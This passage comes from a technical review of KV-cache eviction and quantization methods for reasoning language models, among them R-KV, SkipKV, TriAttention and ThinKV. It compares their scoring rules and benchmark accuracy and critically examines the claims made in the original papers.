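|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 74.7 | 62.0 |
| LazyEviction | 72.7 | 60.4 |
| TOVA | 66.3 | 56.2 |
| H2O | 62.2 | 56.0 |
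| RaaS | 39.9 | 58.2 |

RaaS did poorly on GSM8K because it protects the prompt from eviction. A question and answer averaged 344 tokens, so the cache held about 172, and the question took up 86 of them. On MATH-500, where answers were longer, RaaS came second. Neither benchmark tested long reasoning here. The average MATH-500 output was only 584 tokens, and the full-cache accuracy of 62 percent is about 20 points below what *LongFlow* and *TriAttention* report for the same model.

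Some of LazyEviction's advantage comes from deleting tokens less often. When Zhang and colleagues gave the other rules the same delay on GSM8K, with a cache of 192 tokens, H2O and RaaS each gained almost 4 points of accuracy and TOVA gained about 1. LazyEviction still led with 73.6 percent, ahead of TOVA at 71.3. Removing the exponential term lowered LazyEviction's accuracy to 69.7 percent, so tracking the gaps seems to help.

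### Scoring from the current step alone

Keeping a history takes memory and time. LongFlow, the method of Su and colleagues, keeps none and evicts the token that contributes least to the attention output at the current step:

score(i) = aₜ(i) × Σₗ |vᵢ,ₗ|

The sum adds the absolute values of the numbers in the token's value vector, so a token with a high weight can still get a low score if those absolute values are small.

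Su and colleagues derive the score from the goal of changing the next attention output as little as possible. The next query is not yet known, so they use the current one, based on evidence that successive queries are usually very similar. Removing a token also raises the attention weights of all the others, but they leave this effect out of the score. The effect is small for tokens that receive little attention but large for an attention sink. Because a sink has a small value vector, its score is too low to reflect the damage that removing it would do.

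The assumption about queries has less support in long reasoning than it seems to. Su and colleagues shortened SnapKV's window to show that a rule needs few queries, and accuracy declined only slightly. But they tested this on LongBench, which has long inputs, a setting they consider different from reasoning. They acknowledge that the current query may be a poor guide when the text changes direction abruptly, such as when a model switches topic or calls a tool.

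LongFlow is fast because its scoring is simple. The model already computes each token's contribution during attention, so the software can score tokens in the same pass and overwrite the lowest-scoring one with the new token. On an A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory, Qwen3-1.7B produced 11.8 times as many tokens per second with LongFlow as with the full cache, and about four times as many as with the other compression methods. Each output was 16,000 tokens long, and the compressed cache held 3,200 tokens.

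Compression reduces accuracy more than the paper's summary suggests. For Qwen3-8B with the same cache size, Su and colleagues report an average loss of about 1.3 percentage points over eight benchmarks. This matches an average that weights every question equally, and 43 percent of the questions come from GSM8K, where the model did slightly better with compression. If each benchmark counts equally, the loss is about 5.5 points. Accuracy fell most on the two AIME sets, which usually need long traces. It dropped from 60 to 50 percent on the 2024 problems and from 47 to 27 percent on the 2025 problems, though these figures are imprecise because each set has only 30 problems.

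### Predicting future attention

All of these rules rely on the attention a token has already received. *TriAttention* describes a way to estimate the attention a token will receive later, using a regularity in how models encode position.

Most current models use rotary position embedding. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with some pairs rotating faster than others. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between them. Old queries are a poor substitute for future ones because they are rotated according to their own positions. A rule that scores tokens with past queries can therefore use only the latest few, and it may delete a token that happened to receive little attention from them.

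Before the rotation, however, the queries of most heads point in nearly the same direction, whatever the text or position. The researchers measure this by dividing the length of the average query by the average length of the queries, which gives 1 if all of them point the same way. In Qwen3-8B the ratio exceeded 0.95 for 85 to 90 percent of heads. The average query of a head can thus stand in for queries the model has not produced yet, and the expected attention score of a stored key at distance Δ is:

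expected score(Δ) = Σ_f |q̄_f| × |k_f| × cos(ω_f Δ + φ_f)

Here f indexes the pairs of numbers, |q̄_f| and |k_f| are the lengths of the average query and the stored key in that pair, ω_f is the speed of rotation, and φ_f is the angle between the two before rotation. Because the cosines depend on distance, each head attends more to tokens at certain distances. If a head attends most to tokens about 500 positions back, a token 100 positions back may get little attention now but should get more 400 steps later.

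TriAttention averages this score over 17 future distances, from 1 to 65,536 tokens ahead, and adds a term based on the key's length, which gets more weight when a head's queries vary more. After every 128 new tokens, it deletes the lowest-scoring tokens in the cache. When several attention heads share one KV head, each scores the tokens on its own scale, and TriAttention uses each token's highest score. The average queries come from a single run over sample text. The choice of text hardly matters, since HTML from Google's homepage worked about as well as chat data.

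With a cache of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 42.1 percent on AIME 2024 with TriAttention. That is better than SnapKV's 34.6 percent but still far below the 57.1 percent of the full cache. Without the distance formula the score dropped to 18.8 percent, so the geometry does much of the work. Larger caches closed most of the gap:

| Benchmark | Cache budget (tokens) | Full-cache accuracy (%) | TriAttention accuracy (%) | Throughput gain |
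|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | 69.6 | 68.4 | 6.3× |
| AIME 2025 | 3,072 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 2.5× |
| AIME 2024 | 4,096 | 57.1 | 54.6 | 1.9× |

The gain is smallest where the model needs the most cache, so a figure from easy problems would overstate the benefit on hard ones. The paper also claims a 10.7-fold memory saving on AIME 2025, but this is the ratio of 32,768 to 3,072 tokens and applies only to a trace that runs to the maximum length.

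The prediction is moderately accurate. In the paper's main example, predicted and actual attention scores correlate at 0.72, but only 13 percent of the heads in Qwen3-8B exceed 0.70, and about half exceed 0.50. The researchers also tested whether the method loses information the model still needs by having the model simulate a search through a network, which requires remembering the path taken so far. TriAttention with 2,048 tokens performed about as well as the full cache on searches of up to 16 steps, but worse beyond 18.

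The same paper compares several of these rules on AIME 2024, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with 30 percent of the cache. H2O scored 33.3 percent, RaaS 36.7, LazyEviction 43.3 and TriAttention 46.7, the same score as with the full cache. The newer methods scored higher, but the figures for H2O and RaaS come from the LazyEviction researchers. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so TriAttention beat LazyEviction by one problem. The comparison also leaves out random eviction, which would show how much of the accuracy depends on attention.

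## Discarding repeated reflections

Reasoning models often repeat themselves, and a rule that scores tokens only by attention tends to keep the repetitions. R-KV, which Cai and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, adds a redundancy score that estimates how closely each cached token resembles the others. It can therefore discard a token that receives a lot of attention if the cache holds similar ones.

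### How repetitive the traces are

Cai and colleagues compared the outputs of three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with the reference solutions for MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The outputs were 8 to 14 times longer, and single words and pairs of words recurred 5 to 7 times as often. In one example, a model has to find how many of 30 students leave class early if 10 percent do. After about 200 words of reasoning, it reconsiders the problem 13 times over another 581 words and keeps concluding that 3 students leave.

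The researchers say their analysis shows that over half of the tokens in R1's traces contribute little to performance, but length and word counts can't establish this. That would require removing passages and checking whether the answer changes. Reference solutions are also a strict standard of comparison, because they are edited write-ups that leave out the search for a method. Longer texts also reuse words more. As a rule of thumb, the number of different words grows with roughly the square root of a text's length, so a text ten times as long would use each word about three times as often. The measured increase is larger, which suggests that the traces really are repetitive, but part of it reflects length alone.

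Nikankin and colleagues provide better evidence of redundancy, since they removed at least two-thirds of the steps from finished traces without losing the answer. Even so, repeated checking can be useful. In the trace about 66666, the model rechecked its first answer, 20, and corrected it to 19. A check that corrects a mistake may begin with the same words as one that confirms the result.

### Why attention keeps duplicates

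SnapKV scores tokens by the attention they receive from the latest queries, which can lead it to keep duplicates. When a model restates a conclusion, its queries resemble those from the previous time and match the keys of the earlier copies. All those copies then receive high attention, although the model may need only one. In the example about the students, SnapKV kept several copies of "3 students are leaving early" and fragments such as "But in the initial", which left less room for the rest of the reasoning.

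R-KV kept tokens from a wider range of positions than SnapKV on the same kind of problem and reached the right answer where SnapKV failed. Cai and colleagues show this with pictures of the tokens each method kept, but they do not measure how often attention preserves duplicates across many traces.

### How R-KV chooses tokens

R-KV lets the model write 128 tokens into a buffer, then reduces the cache and buffer together to the cache budget. It always keeps the last 8 tokens, called observation tokens. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it keeps 1,016 of the other 1,144 and evicts 128 before the model continues. R-KV does not specifically protect the question's tokens from eviction.

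The importance score I uses the attention from the 8 observation tokens, whose queries R-KV has to store. When several attention heads share one KV head, it takes the highest of their scores for each token before applying softmax. It then gives each token the highest weight found among its neighbours, which tends to keep short stretches of text together, and averages over the eight queries:

I(i) = (1/8) Σⱼ max aⱼ(m), where m runs over positions near i and j over the 8 observation tokens

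The redundancy score R compares keys. R-KV computes the cosine similarity between the key of each candidate and the keys of all the others, averages the results and applies softmax. With n candidates:

s(i) = (1/n) Σⱼ cos(kᵢ, kⱼ), leaving out j = i

R(i) = exp(s(i)) ÷ Σⱼ exp(s(j))

If R-KV penalised every copy of a passage, it could lose the content. It is therefore meant to spare the most recent copies by setting some similarities to zero before averaging. Cai and colleagues say on their project page that only older near-duplicates count as redundant. But the formula in the paper removes each token's similarity to its own latest matches, so older copies benefit as well, and in a group of three identical tokens all three end up with the same score.

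The final score combines the two parts, and R-KV keeps the tokens with the highest values:

Z(i) = λ I(i) − (1 − λ) R(i), with λ = 0.1

The invented example below has six candidates and room for four. The model has written the answer "3" three times, and these copies have a similarity of 0.9 to one another. All other pairs have a similarity of 0.1. Following the stated aim, the newest copy's similarity to the older copies is set to zero.

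| Token | Importance I | Mean similarity s | Redundancy R | Score Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30" in the question | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.152 | −0.127 | Keep |
| "10" in the question | 0.08 | 0.083 | 0.152 | −0.129 | Keep |
| "27", the students who stay | 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.152 | −0.132 | Keep |
| "3", first copy | 0.30 | 0.350 | 0.198 | −0.149 | Evict |
| "3", second copy | 0.22 | 0.350 | 0.198 | −0.157 | Evict |
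| "3", newest copy | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.147 | −0.107 | Keep |

The first copy receives more attention than any other token, but R-KV evicts it because it is a duplicate. A rule based on importance alone would have kept all three copies and "30", and evicted "10" and "27".

Duplicates have a much weaker effect in a cache of realistic size, because R-KV's redundancy score averages similarity over all candidates. With 1,144 candidates, 13 exact copies of a token raise its mean similarity by only about 0.01. A token with no copies can score higher if its key is moderately similar to most of the others. The score therefore partly measures how typical a key is.

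### The balance between importance and redundancy

With λ at 0.1, the formula gives redundancy nine times the weight of importance, but this overstates redundancy's influence on the ranking. Attention concentrates on a few tokens, so importance scores vary widely, while redundancy scores lie close together. Cai and colleagues found that attention already begins to dominate the ranking when λ exceeds 0.1.

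Of the values of λ tested on MATH-500 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 0.1 gave the highest accuracy. Accuracy was lowest at the two extremes, where R-KV uses only redundancy (λ = 0) or only attention (λ = 1). The poor result for attention alone is good evidence that the redundancy score helps, since the rest of the procedure stayed the same.

The poor result for redundancy alone is harder to interpret. Without attention scores, R-KV may discard the attention sinks at the start of the text, and that loss alone could explain the low accuracy. Testing redundancy alone while always keeping the sinks would have shown whether attention scores contribute anything beyond protecting them.

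### How accurate R-KV is

Cai and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question, which makes their results less noisy than those from a single run. The table gives accuracy at the cache budgets they describe as lossless. The share is the budget divided by the average length of the model's outputs with a full cache.

| Model and benchmark | Budget (tokens) | Share of average output | Full cache (%) | R-KV (%) | SnapKV (%) |
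|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME 2024 | 1,536 | 10% | 49.8 | 51.6 | 26.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 1,024 | 34% | 82.4 | 81.3 | 74.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME 2024 | 3,072 | 25% | 65.7 | 64.3 | 52.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, MATH-500 | 1,536 | 54% | 94.6 | 92.7 | 90.9 |

"Lossless" is accurate only for the Llama model on AIME. R-KV lost between 1 and 2 points in the other three cases, a small loss for the memory saved.

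The shares make R-KV look more effective on harder problems, mainly because the outputs are longer. The Llama model wrote an average of about 3,000 tokens on a MATH-500 problem and 15,500 on an AIME problem. Its budget was half again as large on AIME, but fell from 34 to 10 percent of the output length. The researchers point out that the number of tokens is more useful to an operator than the share. Much smaller budgets seriously reduce accuracy. With 512 tokens, the Llama model's accuracy on AIME fell to 29.5 percent.

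Some larger budgets produced better results than the full cache. The Llama model scored 53.9 percent on AIME with 2,560 tokens, 4 points above its full-cache score. Cai and colleagues attribute such gains to removing noise, but they did not test this explanation. With 64 responses to each of 30 problems, random variation between responses would rarely produce a gap this large, but 30 problems are too few to show that compression would improve accuracy on others. For the Qwen model, they claim 105 percent of full-cache accuracy with 4,096 tokens, but their detailed results, 67.5 percent with compression and 65.7 percent with the full cache, give 103 percent.

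The only rival method in these tests is SnapKV, which Cai and colleagues ran after every 128 tokens with the same budget as R-KV. The comparison is a reasonable test of considering redundancy as well as attention, but it doesn't show whether R-KV beats rules designed for decoding, such as H2O. It also leaves out random eviction, the subject of *Random Attention* (2026). That paper credits R-KV's researchers with showing that reasoning traces repeat information still in use, and adds that attention heads also hold redundant copies.

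Both benchmarks test mathematics, where a model often restates the same few numbers and needs only a short final answer. Similar passages may be less interchangeable in other domains. In code, for instance, two lines can differ by only one variable name, and the program may need both.

### Finding repeated sentences

R-KV's throughput gain comes mostly from fitting more requests into a batch, so its accuracy in batches matters. Tian, Azizi and colleagues (2025) found in *SkipKV* that this accuracy fell substantially when the distilled Llama model decoded ten requests at once. They suspect the cause is padding, the filler tokens that some software adds to shorter prompts to make all prompts in a batch the same length. Padding takes up part of each request's cache budget, and prompts in a single MATH-500 batch could differ in length by more than 400 tokens.

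Tian and colleagues also found that R-KV made traces longer. On AIME 2024 with a budget of 2,220 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote 12,000 tokens on average, compared with 11,132 with the full cache. In one MATH-500 example, the model had to simplify 6(1 + 2i) − 3i and checked its answer eight times. R-KV had deleted numbers from the working and kept fragments of the answer, such as the 9 from the pair (6, 9). Tian and colleagues think such fragments lead the model to check its work again. If they are right, removing repetition from the cache can cause more repetition in the text. They support this explanation only with selected examples.

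SkipKV therefore looks for whole sentences that repeat. It divides the trace mainly at line breaks and represents each sentence by the average of its tokens' vectors from the model's last layer. When two sentences have a cosine similarity above a threshold of at least 0.95, SkipKV marks the earlier one as redundant and lowers the score of all its tokens:

score(i) = Z(i) − similarity between the two sentences

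Ordinary token scores are around 0.1, so a deduction of 0.95 or more makes SkipKV evict the marked sentence first. If the cache is still over budget, SkipKV evicts more tokens using R-KV's score. One close match is enough to mark a sentence, whereas a single match hardly changes R-KV's average.

SkipKV has two other components. The first, called steering, adds a vector to the model's internal activations to discourage further checking, and it grows stronger as the model writes more sentences containing words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". The second sorts prompts by length before forming batches, which reduces padding. Tian and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 with the distilled 7B Qwen model, which scored 46.7 percent with the full cache:

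| Method | 2,220 tokens (%) | 3,072 tokens (%) | 4,096 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-KV | 36.7 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| R-KV with sentence scoring | 40.0 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| With steering added | 40.0 | 43.3 | 40.0 |
| With sorted prompts added (SkipKV) | 50.0 | 53.3 | 50.0 |

With sentence scoring, the model solved only one more of the 30 problems at each budget. With sorted prompts, a change unrelated to repetition, it solved three more.

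SkipKV's sentence scoring was more accurate than R-KV in vLLM, a widely used serving program that doesn't need padding. With 64 requests in a batch and a budget of 512 tokens, SkipKV scored 84.4 percent on GSM8K and R-KV scored 73.8. With 8 requests, the scores were 88.6 and 87.1. Padding can't explain why R-KV was less accurate in the larger batch, and Tian and colleagues don't offer another reason. Requests in a batch should not affect one another's answers, so the drop may come from the software rather than R-KV's scoring rule.

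The same researchers found that, with the full cache, the share of near-identical sentences was up to 1.7 times as high in incorrect AIME answers as in correct ones. R-KV reduced such sentences in incorrect answers by at most 11 percent, and SkipKV reduced them by more than twice as much. Steering probably accounts for part of SkipKV's larger reduction, because it acts directly on what the model writes, while eviction only changes what the model can attend to.

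### Comparing tokens with recent text

R-KV has to compare every pair of keys, which is over a million comparisons for each head when the budget is 1,024 tokens. A cheaper method from Behnam, Sobhani and colleagues (2026), in *RoCoKV*, compares each key with the average direction of the last 8 keys. It lowers the token's attention score according to this similarity r, which counts as zero if negative:

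score(i) = attention score(i) × (1 − 0.1 × r(i))

The reduction is at most 10 percent. This rule also detects a different kind of repetition than R-KV does. If the model stated something twice and has since moved on, neither copy resembles the recent text, so the rule penalizes neither.

Like Quest, RoCoKV evicts nothing during decoding and reads only a small selection of the cache at each step, but it reads more when the model is uncertain about the next token. Its "budget" is the average number of tokens it reads. With a budget of about 83 tokens, the distilled 7B Qwen model scored 67.2 percent on MATH-500 with RoCoKV and 15.2 percent with SkipKV. But SkipKV reduces how much of the cache is stored by permanently deleting everything outside its budget, while RoCoKV reduces only how much is read and can go back to any part of the trace.

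Most of RoCoKV's accuracy comes from adjusting to uncertainty. With a budget of 128 tokens on AIME 2025, the redundancy penalty alone scored 0 percent with both models that Behnam and colleagues tested. The uncertainty rule alone scored 10.0 percent with the Llama model and 11.3 percent with the Qwen model. Together they scored 14.6 and 18.8 percent. The gain from adding the penalty is fragile, because comparing keys with the last 10 tokens instead of 8 lowered the Llama model's score to 10.0 percent, the same as with no penalty.

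Behnam and colleagues also tried detecting repetition between whole thoughts, which they separated at paragraph breaks. A small language model converted each thought into a vector. The reasoning model could then attend only to the question, the latest thoughts and up to eight older thoughts that resembled its current reasoning. The method skipped any older thought that was too similar to one it had already selected.

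Comparing thoughts usually did worse than comparing tokens. With 256 tokens and no uncertainty rule, the Qwen model scored 78.1 percent on GSM8K with thoughts and 80.6 with tokens. With the uncertainty rule, the Llama model's best score on AIME 2025 was 13.3 percent with thoughts and 26.7 with tokens. On MATH-500, the Qwen model did about equally well with either. These results don't rule out SkipKV's approach, because SkipKV singles out near-identical sentences, while the thought-based method hides all but a few of the older thoughts, including ones the model stated only once.

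## Compressing by type of step and by attention head

Eviction rules that score single tokens do not account for the purpose of a passage. ThinKV sorts a trace into three types of text and stores each type differently. RLKV identifies the attention heads that need the whole trace and keeps only a small part of it for the others. ThinKV matters most for the question of spillover because two of its measurements come from *Thought Anchors*.

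### What ThinKV borrowed

*ThinKV* (Ramachandran, Neseem and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Georgia Tech and NVIDIA, cites Bogdan and colleagues for its tests of importance (resampling with 50 rollouts) and dependence (attention suppression). The main difference from the original tests is that *ThinKV* applies them to segments, typically 100 to 300 tokens long, while *Thought Anchors* applied them to sentences averaging about 30 tokens.

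The researchers ran the importance test with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on AIME problems and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. "Reasoning" segments, which contain systematic thinking, ranked as most important, followed by "execution" segments, which contain calculations or code, and then "transition" segments, which contain doubts and changes of approach.

ThinKV borrowed its method of measurement, but its low ranking of transitions conflicts with the original findings, in which expressions of uncertainty ranked well above calculations. The difference could come from the different model, the longer segments, or the labels, which ThinKV derives from attention patterns and not from the content of the text. ThinKV also describes no filter for rollouts that merely paraphrase the missing segment.

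The dependence test showed that earlier segments lost influence with each transition. Execution segments relied heavily on the text since the last transition, and transitions relied little on anything before them. This is plausible, since a model has less use for the details of an approach it has abandoned. However, the researchers show only maps for individual problems and give no average over many traces.

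### Sorting text by attention sparsity

Rollouts are far too slow to label text while a model writes it, so ThinKV uses attention sparsity instead. Attention sparsity is the share of cached tokens whose attention weight is below 1 percent of the largest weight at that step. If the largest weight is 0.2 and 900 of 1,000 cached tokens receive less than 0.002, the sparsity is 0.9.

In some layers, the sparsity values over a trace cluster around three levels. Ramachandran and colleagues interpreted the levels with keywords, following *SEAL* (2025), a paper on steering reasoning models. They called the highest level transition (text with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively"), the middle level reasoning (words such as "Suppose" and "Verify"), and the lowest level execution (equations and code). ThinKV doesn't use these keywords when it runs.

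The researchers calibrate the thresholds between the types on 100 prompts. For each prompt and layer, they draw a smooth curve of how often each sparsity value occurs. They keep four layers whose curves have three peaks, place a threshold at each of the two low points between peaks, and average the thresholds over prompts and layers. During decoding, ThinKV measures the average sparsity of those four layers every 128 tokens and compares it with the thresholds. In the published pseudocode, the resulting label applies to the next 128 tokens, so it is a guess about text the model has not yet written.

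This step may be fragile. Li (2026), in *Spend Bytes on Breadth*, rebuilt ThinKV from its description because no code was available, and tested it on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In any given layer, at most one of 24 traces showed three peaks. One of the three models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for which Ramachandran and colleagues show three distinct levels.

Thresholds calibrated on a full cache also failed once compression began, because sparsity depends on how many tokens the cache holds. Between 61 and 100 percent of segments then received the same label, and almost none were labeled transitions. Li had to recalibrate on compressed traces, choosing thresholds that split the segments into equal thirds.

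### How a segment shrinks

ThinKV stores reasoning and execution segments at 4 bits per number and transitions at 2 bits. It treats the prompt as reasoning. Each 2-bit number is −1, 0 or +1 multiplied by a scale. Every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale, which adds half a bit per number.

Whenever a transition segment ends, ThinKV cuts every earlier segment to the next size in the series 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 tokens. If the cache exceeds its budget and no transition has made room, ThinKV cuts the oldest segment of the least important type present to its next size. To reduce a segment to n tokens, it groups the segment's keys into n clusters and keeps one key and its value from each. This selection does not use attention weights and is closer to R-KV's removal of similar keys than to an importance score.

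The table follows one execution segment of the distilled Llama 8B model, which needs 131,072 bytes per token at 16 bits.

| Stage | Tokens kept | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, for comparison | 128 | 16.8 |
| Stored at 4 bits plus scales | 128 | 4.7 |
| After the first transition | 64 | 2.4 |
| After the second | 32 | 1.2 |
| After the third | 16 | 0.6 |
| After the fourth | 8 | 0.3 |
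| After the fifth and all later ones | 4 | 0.15 |

The segment ends up at less than 1 percent of its uncompressed size. However, ThinKV keeps at least four tokens from each segment, which limits how much it can compress a trace. A trace of 32,768 tokens, about the longest output the experiments allowed, has 256 segments, and four tokens from each would fill a budget of 1,024.

### How accurate ThinKV is

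With a budget of 1,024 tokens, ThinKV used less than 3.67 percent of the full cache's memory on AIME and LiveCodeBench. The budget is about 11 percent of the average AIME output, which was 9,020 tokens long, and 7 percent of the average LiveCodeBench output. Lower precision accounts for the rest of the saving. Ramachandran and colleagues report these results at that budget:

| Model | Benchmark | Full cache (%) | ThinKV (%) |
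|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench | 47.9 | 45.8 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME | 73.3 | 70.3 |
| QwQ-32B | LiveCodeBench | 55.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench | 55.6 | 53.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | LiveCodeBench | 77.8 | 76.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | LiveCodeBench | 69.4 | 67.5 |

The paper reports a loss of 1 percent or less for most models and datasets, but only the first of these eight results is within that range. The others lost between 1.4 and 5 points. These losses are small for so little memory, and the competing methods did worse. R-KV scored 46.7 percent on AIME with the Llama model and the same number of tokens. KIVI, which stores everything at 2 bits, scored 40.0 percent with the 14B Qwen model. The AIME set has only 30 problems, 15 from each of two years, so a gap of about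 3 points represents one problem.

Li obtained much lower scores from the rebuilt version, even though its cache had more room. The cache could use as many bytes as 1,024 tokens take at 16 bits, enough for several times as many tokens at ThinKV's precision. Qwen3-8B dropped from 74.2 to 43.8 percent on AIME 2024 and from 65.4 to 27.5 percent on AIME 2025. The Llama model lost 6 and 2 points on the same tests. A distilled 7B Qwen model scored zero on AIME 2025 with ThinKV's number formats because its keys contain very large constant offsets. It recovered once Li subtracted each segment's average key. Li warns that choices made in rebuilding the method may explain part of the gap, and did not check the rebuilt version against any result in the original paper.

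Ramachandran and colleagues also tested the two halves of ThinKV separately, using GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench:

| Average precision | Token budget | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | none | 77.8 |
| 3.5 bits | none | 77.8 |
| 16 bits | 2,048 | 77.8 |
| 16 bits | 1,024 | 76.9 |
| 16 bits | 512 | 62.5 |
| 3.8 bits | 1,024 | 76.4 |

Accuracy depended far more on the number of tokens kept than on their precision. Halving the budget from 1,024 to 512 tokens lowered accuracy by 14 points, while reducing precision from 16 bits to under 4 did not lower it at all alone and lowered it by half a point when combined with eviction. But quantization alone lengthened traces, by a factor of up to 5.1 with the distilled Llama model, so it hardly raised throughput. Combining it with eviction avoided most of this growth. The researchers suspect that eviction has a steadying effect but do not explain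 how.

When the researchers lowered the floor from four tokens to zero, allowing entire segments to be removed, accuracy collapsed and the model fell into endless loops. In one example, an AIME problem about a 9-kilometre walk and a stop at a coffee shop, GPT-OSS-20B correctly reduced the problem to x² − 6.4x + 2.4 = 0 and only had to apply the quadratic formula. Instead it wrote "I'm stuck" and "I'm failing" over and over.

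They attribute the loop to the loss of a whole transition segment. They also found that a few transitions had unusually high importance in the rollouts, although transitions ranked last on average. A type with low average importance can thus include segments that the model needs, and the four-token floor protects against losing such a segment entirely. The paper doesn't report how often the loops occurred.

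### What the borrowed measurements decided

Under the importance ranking, reasoning would be stored at 8 bits, execution at 4 and transitions at 2. The researchers found in testing that reasoning did about as well at 4 bits, and all their reported experiments use 4 bits for reasoning and execution and 2 for transitions. The ranking of reasoning above execution therefore affects only which segment shrinks first when the cache is over budget.

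A separate experiment supports even the use of 2 bits for transitions. In an appendix, Ramachandran and colleagues lowered the precision of one segment type at a time and kept the other two at 8 bits. Transitions tolerated 2 bits and execution tolerated 4, while the keys of reasoning segments were the most sensitive. Because this experiment measures the damage from rounding directly, it could have justified the low precision of transitions without any rollouts.

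The dependence test had more influence on the design because it is the stated reason for ThinKV's main eviction rule, which shrinks all earlier segments at every transition. ThinKV does not compare this rule with shrinking segments on a fixed schedule. The researchers chose other settings by trial, including the number of layers, the number of types and the four-token floor. They based the 128-token interval on the typical segment length, and trials with other intervals supported it.

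Shuffling the labels among segments, while keeping the number of segments of each type the same, would show whether the types matter. Neither the paper nor its appendices include this control. The closest experiment varied the number of types on LiveCodeBench with the distilled Llama model, and three types gave the highest accuracy. But with fewer than three types there are no transitions, so ThinKV shrinks segments only when the cache is full. The experiment therefore changes when eviction happens as well as the labels.

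Ordinary language models do not show the three levels of sparsity, so an appendix test of ThinKV on 60 long writing tasks treated all text as one type and stored it at 4 bits. A language model graded the results. Llama 8B scored 67.9 with ThinKV, 68.1 with H2O and 66.5 with the full cache, and Phi 14B scored 63.8, 61.5 and 62.9 respectively. The clustering and the lower precision can evidently work without labels on essays and stories, where losing a detail matters less than in mathematics. For reasoning, the borrowing is documented, but nobody has measured how much it improves accuracy.

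### More tokens or more precision

ThinKV combines eviction with quantization, and Li studied how best to divide a fixed number of bytes between the two. The baseline runs SnapKV during decoding and keeps B tokens at 16 bits. The alternatives choose tokens in the same way but round the older ones to b bits, which makes room for more of them:

tokens kept = 160 + (B − 160) × 16 ÷ (b + 0.5)

The 160 is the approximate number of recent tokens that stay at 16 bits, and the extra 0.5 covers the scales. The space of 512 full-precision tokens holds 1,411 tokens at 4 bits or 2,412 at 2 bits. All versions keep the whole prompt and don't count it towards the budget. On AIME 2025, the accuracy was:

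| Model | Full cache (%) | 512 tokens, 16 bits (%) | 1,411 tokens, 4 bits (%) | 2,412 tokens, 2 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 41.2 | 20.4 | 29.2 | 35.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 31.2 | 26.2 | 30.4 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.4 | 5.8 | 21.7 | 41.2 |

Li's method, BreadthKV, picks 2, 3 or 4 bits for each model and budget by testing all three on a calibration set of 60 older AIME problems. It beat the full-precision baseline in 17 of 18 settings, by an average of 17.4 points, though Qwen3-8B accounts for most of that average. Always using 2 bits did about as well. A 1-bit version failed, answering at most 12 percent of the calibration problems correctly.

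An offline test suggests why the number of tokens kept matters so much. Li calculated how much future attention an eviction rule would miss even if it knew which tokens later queries would attend to. The rule missed about 13 percent when it kept a tenth of the tokens. When a model returns to an earlier result, it can still attend to a coarsely stored token but not to an evicted one.

The runs that never finished fit this explanation. On the AIME problems with Qwen3-8B and the smaller budget, 91 percent of runs with full-precision eviction reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, compared with 40 percent at 2 bits. Li suspects that eviction deletes the record of earlier checks, so the model repeats them, but has not tested this. In Li's experiments, the baseline's outputs were 1.1 to 2 times as long as those with a full cache, whereas Ramachandran and colleagues found that eviction did not make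 traces longer.

Setting precision separately for each part of the cache brought no further gain. RDKV, a 2026 method that sets the number of bits separately for each value token and each position in the keys, scored 1 point lower than BreadthKV on average and used 27 percent more memory over the course of a run. Li's version of ThinKV scored 12.3 points lower than BreadthKV but used somewhat less memory. If these results hold for other models, ThinKV's labels guide a less important decision than how many tokens to keep.

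These findings may not hold in other settings, because the three models were small, the questions came from mathematics and science, and Li simulated the rounding in software. Li also cites *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2026), which tested eviction and quantization separately on Qwen3 models of many sizes and found that 2-bit storage reduced accuracy. That study used budgets of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, and with budgets that large there is less to gain from keeping extra tokens at lower precision.

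### Keeping the whole trace for some heads

*Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that any rule that deletes tokens from every head will eventually remove a step the model needs. Its method, RLKV, keeps the full cache for some heads and only the first few and most recent tokens for the rest.

To find the heads that need everything, the researchers compute each head's output twice, once with the whole cache and once with the restricted one, and mix the two:

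output = α × output with whole cache + (1 − α) × output with restricted cache

Each KV head has its own α between 0 and 1. The distilled Llama 8B model has 32 layers of 8 KV heads, so training adjusts just 256 numbers and leaves the model's weights alone. The model answers each mathematics problem four times, and each answer earns a reward that depends only on whether it is correct. Training then favours answers that did better than the other three:

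advantage = (reward − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If three of the four answers are correct and rewards are 1 or 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. A penalty proportional to the average α pushes every α towards zero. A head should therefore keep a high α only if the model gives worse answers when that head loses access to distant text.

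This procedure can make the model progressively worse. If all four answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and provide no training signal, so only the penalty acts. It lowers α further, which degrades the model again. Du and colleagues prevented this by training on 3,000 problems that the model could already solve with a full cache. They also weakened the penalty as the mean reward declined, and switched it off when the reward dropped to about 0.5. Training took 22 to 40 GPU-hours per model.

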